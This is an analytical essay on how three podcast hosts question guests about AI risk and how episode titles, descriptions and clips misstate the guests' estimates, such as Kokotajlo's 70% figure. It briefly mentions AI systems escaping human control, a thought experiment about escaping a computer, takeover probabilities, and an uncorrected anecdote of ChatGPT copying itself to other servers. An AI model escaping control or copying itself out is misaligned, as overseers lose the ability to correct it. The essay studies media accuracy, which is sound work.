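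Rogan reached simulation theory after 37 minutes and stayed on it for about half an hour. The conversation then moved to IQ tests, Warren Buffett's diet, ageing, fame and protesters who block roads. Apart from a few minutes about Sam Altman, Rogan didn't return to AI at any length until more than an hour and a half into the conversation.

Rogan can press a guest, as he did with Yampolskiy on the simulation argument. Yampolskiy holds that simulated worlds will one day vastly outnumber the real one, so people are almost certainly in a simulation already. Rogan replied that there must be a time before anyone has invented such a thing, and asked why that time should not be now. He returned to this objection repeatedly, and more than an hour after first raising it he still said he was not on board. He never challenged the claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable as persistently, probably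 because he already believed it.

The hosts also differ in which terms they ask guests to define. Fridman asked Yampolskiy what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how it differed from human-level intelligence. When Yampolskiy cited prediction-market forecasts of AGI by 2026, Fridman asked what definition they were based on. Rogan asked about words that were new to him, such as "wireheading", which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. When Yampolskiy said that AGI has no specific definition, Rogan moved on to the Turing test. Bartlett asks for definitions for the listener's sake. He had Hinton explain what a phishing attack was "for anyone that doesn't know", and asked him what "indignant" meant.

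### What the hosts themselves believe

Fridman says at the start that he is excited about the future and believes it will be a good one, but that people must not ignore the risks. Later he tells Yampolskiy that AGI is still far away, that humans frighten him more than AI does, and that people facing danger can usually find a defense. An hour in, he says that many of his disagreements are "just playing Devil's Advocate". That may be so, but they are consistent with his stated beliefs, so a listener can't easily tell which objections he holds and which he is trying out.

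Rogan is both more frightened and more hopeful, so he tends to go along with whichever feeling his guest brings out. In 2025 he objected to a proposal in Congress to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill two days before the Yampolskiy episode came out. In that episode he said he felt "gaslit" by people who claim they can control superintelligence. Yet he was cheered by a story about several AIs that had thanked one another and begun speaking Sanskrit, which sounds like a loose version of an Anthropic report about two copies of its Claude model. In September 2026 he followed his "crazy hope" about AI in government with the remark "we're in trouble".

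A host's questioning matters most when the guest runs an AI company. Sam Altman appeared on The Joe Rogan Experience in October 2023. In an interview with another guest 21 months later, according to Speak AI's transcript, Rogan said that talking to Altman was like talking to a politician in an election campaign whose every answer had been through a focus group. He added that such people will leave the studio and go on building a monster that destroys the human race. That was the harshest thing he said about anyone in the industry during the interview, and he said it to a guest who agreed with him.

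Bartlett thinks about AI partly as a businessman, and his questions to Hinton started from the interests of companies. When Hinton brought up European regulation, Bartlett said he went "back and forward" on it, then worried that Europeans were getting new AI products late and losing productivity. After Hinton described how the profit motive leads social media companies to show people ever more extreme material, Bartlett suggested that "we almost can't blame the company". Hinton replied that this was exactly why companies needed strong regulation.

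### Complaints about unchallenged guests

In December 2024 the BBC World Service published an investigation of health episodes of The Diary of a CEO. It found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode, including that a ketogenic diet could treat cancer, and criticised Bartlett for letting guests make them with little or no challenge. Some reports give the sample as 15 episodes and others as 23. Most likely, the BBC examined 23 and averaged only the 15 in which it found harmful claims. That would make about 210 claims, or roughly nine per episode across all 23. Bartlett's company, Flight Studio, replied that it offered guests freedom of expression and researched them thoroughly, and that the BBC had examined only a small share of its guests.

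The finding doesn't apply directly to Bartlett's AI episodes. Doctors can check a claim about diet and cancer against clinical trials, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way. Hinton is also a leading authority on the technology he was discussing, whereas the BBC's complaint was about guests who contradicted well-established medicine. The habit of clarifying a claim without questioning it may carry over, though. Hinton told Bartlett that cyber attacks had risen by 1,200% between 2023 and 2024, probably because of language models. Bartlett asked what phishing was, but not where the figure came from or how anyone knew the cause. Soon afterwards, he repeated that there had been "an explosion" of attacks.

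Fridman is usually criticised for how he interviews powerful guests. Julia Black's 2023 profile for Business Insider, *Peace, Love, and Hitler*, presented his podcast as a safe space for the technology elite. Fridman did argue with Yampolskiy, but in a way that showed sympathy for the AI companies. He told Yampolskiy that their engineers were brilliant people who constantly ask how to make their systems safe. The fair test is whether he also puts AI critics' arguments to executives. He did so at least once, in March 2023, when he raised Yudkowsky's warning with Altman, who said there was some chance that it was right.

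Fridman's defenders say that his patient listening lets guests present a long argument in full, and the transcripts partly support them. Yampolskiy spent well over ten minutes explaining to Fridman why nobody can fully verify a self-modifying system. This is one of the most technical parts of his case, and Rogan's listeners heard only fragments of it. Fridman also lets guests question him. In 2023, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine being trapped in a computer that belonged to much slower-thinking aliens, and to work out how he would escape. Yudkowsky repeatedly brought him back when he drifted from the premise. The exchange lasted long enough for listeners to see the purpose of the thought experiment, which an eight-minute news interview would not have allowed.

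Yampolskiy explained more to Fridman than to Rogan, largely because Fridman kept disagreeing with him. Rogan gave him just as much time, so patience alone doesn't explain the difference.

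## Titles, trailers and clips, and what audiences take from them

Most people who come across one of these interviews never play it, so for a large share of the public, the title is all they see of the argument. YouTube tells creators that half of all channels and videos get a click 2% to 10% of the times a thumbnail is shown.

| Programme | Usual form of title | Title for Roman Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
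| The Diary of a CEO | The guest's credentials, then a claim or warning | "The AI Safety Expert", followed by "These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030!" |
| The Joe Rogan Experience | A number and a name | "#2345 - Roman Yampolskiy" |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | A name and topics | "Roman Yampolskiy: Dangers of Superintelligent AI" |

Of the three episode titles, only Fridman's makes it clear that Yampolskiy came to warn about superintelligence. Rogan's makes no claim that could be exaggerated, but it is useless to someone who has never heard of Yampolskiy. Bartlett's is attention-grabbing but leaves out the extinction argument.

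Fridman's titles can be alarming too. He called his 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization", which fairly describes what Yudkowsky came to talk about.

The openings differ in a similar way. Rogan goes almost straight into the conversation. Fridman usually starts with a single excerpt. For the Yampolskiy episode, he chose one in which Yampolskiy sees no good long-term outcome from superintelligence, then distinguishes everyone dying from everyone wishing they were dead. The excerpt is frightening, but it presents Yampolskiy's reasoning in his own order. Bartlett's episodes tend to open with a trailer of dramatic lines cut together from different parts of the interview.

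Bartlett has said that his team tests titles and thumbnails on audiences instead of relying on taste. Such tests tend to favour bad news. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 headline variants that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. A producer with no view on AI could therefore end up with alarming titles by keeping whichever version won. YouTube's own testing tool picks the winner by watch time, not clicks, which should penalise a title that viewers feel has tricked them, but it doesn't penalise an inaccurate title if viewers keep watching.

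### Kokotajlo's 70%

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI until April 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, thinking at the time that this meant giving up the right to his shares in it. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might escape human control. His interview with Bartlett came out on 13 July 2026, four days after the project's second scenario.

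The listing for The Diary Of A CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) describes a 70% risk in three different ways. In the title, AI has a 70% chance of "Going Horribly Wrong". The first sentence of the description has "a 70% chance AI leads to human extinction". In a list of topics further down, Kokotajlo "puts the odds of catastrophe as high as 70%".

In the opening of the interview, Kokotajlo calls extinction one possibility among several. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *Don't misread what the 70% means* that the 70% figure covers any very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that Kokotajlo corrects himself on this point. The interview's title is therefore a reasonable paraphrase, but the first sentence of its description is wrong about the interview.

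This matters because takeover and extinction can have quite different probabilities. Paul Christiano's *My views on "doom"* (2023) is a useful comparison, since Christiano, an alignment researcher who also used to work at OpenAI, estimated them separately. He gave 22% for an AI takeover and 11% for most people dying as a result of one. If Kokotajlo thought the same proportion of takeovers would be lethal, his 70% would become 35%, and even that would be for most people dying rather than everyone. (The ratio is Christiano's, and Kokotajlo may well think that takeovers are deadlier.)

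Kokotajlo had used the word "extinction" before Bartlett's producers did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher* reports that he told *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, that there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad". Telecomlive's *AI could lead to human extinction in just 5 years* reports that when asked to clarify, he answered, "Correct. Extinction." Hamamoto's flat statement that Kokotajlo did not put extinction at 70% is right about Bartlett's interview but overlooks this exchange. Kokotajlo himself seems to use the number loosely, dropping "or something similarly bad" when a host pushes him towards one word.

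Kokotajlo's written work doesn't settle the question. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement gives no such percentage, but it does undercut Bartlett's claim that Kokotajlo has "the one plan he thinks could still save us all". Under that plan, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence until 2040. In the discussion below the announcement, a team member calls Plan S, a proposal for a longer delay, serious and says it "might even be better than Plan A". According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo also doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A.

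"FINALLY Speaks" is false, given *The Daily Show*, but other parts of the packaging are fair. The description says superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, and Kokotajlo's median in the interview is 2029. It also links to both scenarios and to a reading list on AI risk, so a listener who doubts the number can check the forecasts. The chapter on the odds of extinction starts almost 41 minutes in and lasts nearly seven minutes, a decent length for a question that many interviewers would settle with a single figure.

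The episode has also circulated under a second title, apparently the one on YouTube, which has no percentage in it. Summify's *He Risked Everything To Warn You* preserves that title. The extinction wording in the episode description has lasted better, since a description that few viewers read can reach many people once other sites copy it. Peter Sobat reprinted the wording on the website Blurred Culture under the second title. Summify's machine-written summary begins with AI leading to extinction "with a 70% probability", but a few lines later it gives a 70% chance of a catastrophe "such as" extinction.

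### Hinton and Bengio

Bartlett's June 2025 Diary of a CEO interview with Geoffrey Hinton is titled "Godfather of AI: I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" The first person makes this look like something Hinton said, but in the interview he was much less certain about superintelligence. He said nobody has dealt with anything smarter than people before, so anyone who claims to know what will happen is "talking nonsense". He hoped that with enough research people would find a way to build systems that never want to harm them. Near the end he said there was still a chance of managing this and that it deserved enormous resources, which suggests he did not think control was already lost.

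The title roughly matches Hinton's view if "control" means control over the race between companies and countries, which he does not expect anyone to stop. Few people scrolling past would read it that way. Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% and called it a gut feeling, but the producers' description gives 20% and omits the caveat.

The mismatch is worse for Yoshua Bengio. The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025) has a title that continues, "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", and then predicts that certain jobs won't exist in 24 months. Bengio opens the conversation by saying that he has become more hopeful. A change of mind by one of the most cited scientists alive is news, and somebody who saw only the title would come away believing the opposite. ("Creator of AI" is also a stretch.)

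Three weeks earlier, The Diary Of A CEO had used the same sentence about two years for Tristan Harris. Two guests might share a forecast, but they are unlikely to have worded it identically. More likely, the producers reused a line that had worked. In June 2026, the title of the show's Mo Gawdat episode, *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), included the line "You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!" A subscriber who took both titles literally would have seen the deadline move from November 2027 to June 2029 in about six months. But the forecasts come from different people, and "everything changes" is too vague for any date to refute.

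Some of Bartlett's titles for The Diary of a CEO are more careful. *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) describes Stuart Russell accurately, and its warning is that 2030 "Might Be" the point of no return. Ed Zitron's episode, in which he argues against the AI industry, has a title as sensational as any other guest's. The programme's packaging favours alarm and confrontation whatever the guest's position, and arguments for AI doom benefit because they supply plenty of both.

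### How clips are chosen and spread

YouTube shows a graph above a video's progress bar of which parts viewers replay most. The Diary of a CEO releases short extracts from old episodes under the label "Most Replayed Moment", which suggests that the producers use this kind of data to choose them. Replays are an odd measure of quality, because people rewind when a passage shocked them, when they want to write something down, or when they didn't follow it. They have less reason to rewind for a qualification. Hinton gave his "10 to 20%" estimate and admitted it was "just gut" a sentence apart, so a clip that included only the estimate would make his guess look like a finding.

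Rogan and Fridman have separate YouTube channels for clips, JRE Clips and Lex Clips. The clips usually run for several minutes on one subject and have titles that describe it, unlike Rogan's full episodes. Several minutes are enough for an objection and an answer, but a clip can only include a challenge if the host made one. Even a faithful clip of Rogan's story about ChatGPT uploading itself to other servers would mislead viewers, because Yampolskiy did not correct it.

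Nobody seems to have systematically compared the three programmes' clips with the full interviews. The Kokotajlo, Hinton and Bengio mismatches all come from Bartlett's programme, partly because his titles contain checkable claims.

Much of the distortion happens after an episode is released. Rogan gives his episodes plain titles, but Gizmodo wrote that his latest would "Make You Question Everything About AI". Reporters also pick out reassuring lines, as when TweakTown reduced a long conversation with Jensen Huang to his dismissal of an AI doomsday.

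Some clips are fake. Bartlett told Hinton that fraudsters had used Bartlett's voice and mannerisms from the podcast to make a video advertisement in which he appeared to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme. His team spent weeks asking Meta to remove it from Facebook and Instagram, but each time another version appeared. People who had lost money wrote to him about it.

### Sponsors

HeyGen, an AI video company, was one of the Kokotajlo episode's three sponsors. Its software can deliver one recording in several languages while keeping the speaker's voice, and can produce artificial presenters. Another sponsor, Stan, offers an AI tool that studies a person's social media posts and suggests new ones. According to Summify, Bartlett mentioned during the interview that he had invested in a company that makes chips for running AI.

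So a listener heard that AI might end in catastrophe and, in the same two hours, heard advertisements for AI products. The two are compatible, even if the pairing looks hypocritical, because Kokotajlo fears future systems that nobody can control, not dubbing software. There is no sign that HeyGen influenced what he said, and it seems unlikely given that he spent two hours attacking the leading AI companies. But sponsors pay to reach listeners, so a title that attracts more of them is worth money whether or not it is accurate.

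### What is known about the effect on audiences

No published study appears to measure whether an episode of these programmes changed what people believe about AI risk. The nearest evidence is about headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

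That result is directly relevant to titles, since a title is a headline. It is also evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. It doesn't show how long the added worry lasts, or what effects a two-hour interview has that a headline doesn't.

The best evidence on repeated exposure to a host comes from politics. In *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics*, Kirill Chmel and colleagues (2025) recruited about 4,700 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow progressive-minded creators for five months around the 2024 election. Participants paid to keep up with creators who covered politics moved towards more liberal policy positions. Creators who mostly talked about other things had a larger effect per political video, apparently because viewers trusted them more. Rogan and Bartlett are in a similar position when they turn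 from fighting or nutrition to AI, so it is reasonable to expect them to persuade people, although opinions on policy differ from beliefs about superintelligence and many of their guests contradict one another.

Studies of AI-safety videos mostly measure how much people watch. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) multiplied viewing minutes by their own subjective ratings of the audience, the accuracy of the message and its importance, then divided by cost. This method can compare the output of different channels, but it doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind.

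Surveys of where people get their news are only slightly more helpful. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 22% of its American sample had come across Rogan discussing or commenting on the news in the previous week, but the question was not about AI.

Even a careful survey would now struggle to separate the podcasts' influence from that of other sources, since someone newly worried about AI could have heard the argument almost anywhere. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that made a video of *AI 2027*, says about a million people read the scenario online in its first weeks and that video versions drew millions more views. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post for a blunder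 or for fear marketing before Anthropic's flotation.

### Whether alarming titles are worth it

The best argument for Bartlett's approach is that a title about which jobs will survive can bring Yampolskiy listeners who are only anxious about work, while a sober title attracts people who already care about AI risk. On this view a crude title does little harm, because listeners will get a more accurate picture from the interview.

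The full episode won't correct a misleading title for the many people who never click, and it may not fully correct it for those who do. In *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014) found that a slightly misleading headline could skew what people remembered or inferred from an article, even when they had read it. The risk of confusion is already high with p(doom), because speakers define doom differently and, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

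It is harder to say whether repeated alarm numbs people. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 brief interventions about climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. But none of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several reduced it. If AI is similar, frightening titles will spread well but produce little action, though this is a guess based on another subject. Sharing still has some value for a campaign that most people have not heard of.

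The trade-off between reach and accuracy is also less severe than producers may think. "Going Horribly Wrong" is a very arresting title, and it is closer to what Kokotajlo told Bartlett than the sentence about extinction underneath it is. A title about Bengio's new hopefulness would also have been surprising, because he is famous for his warnings.
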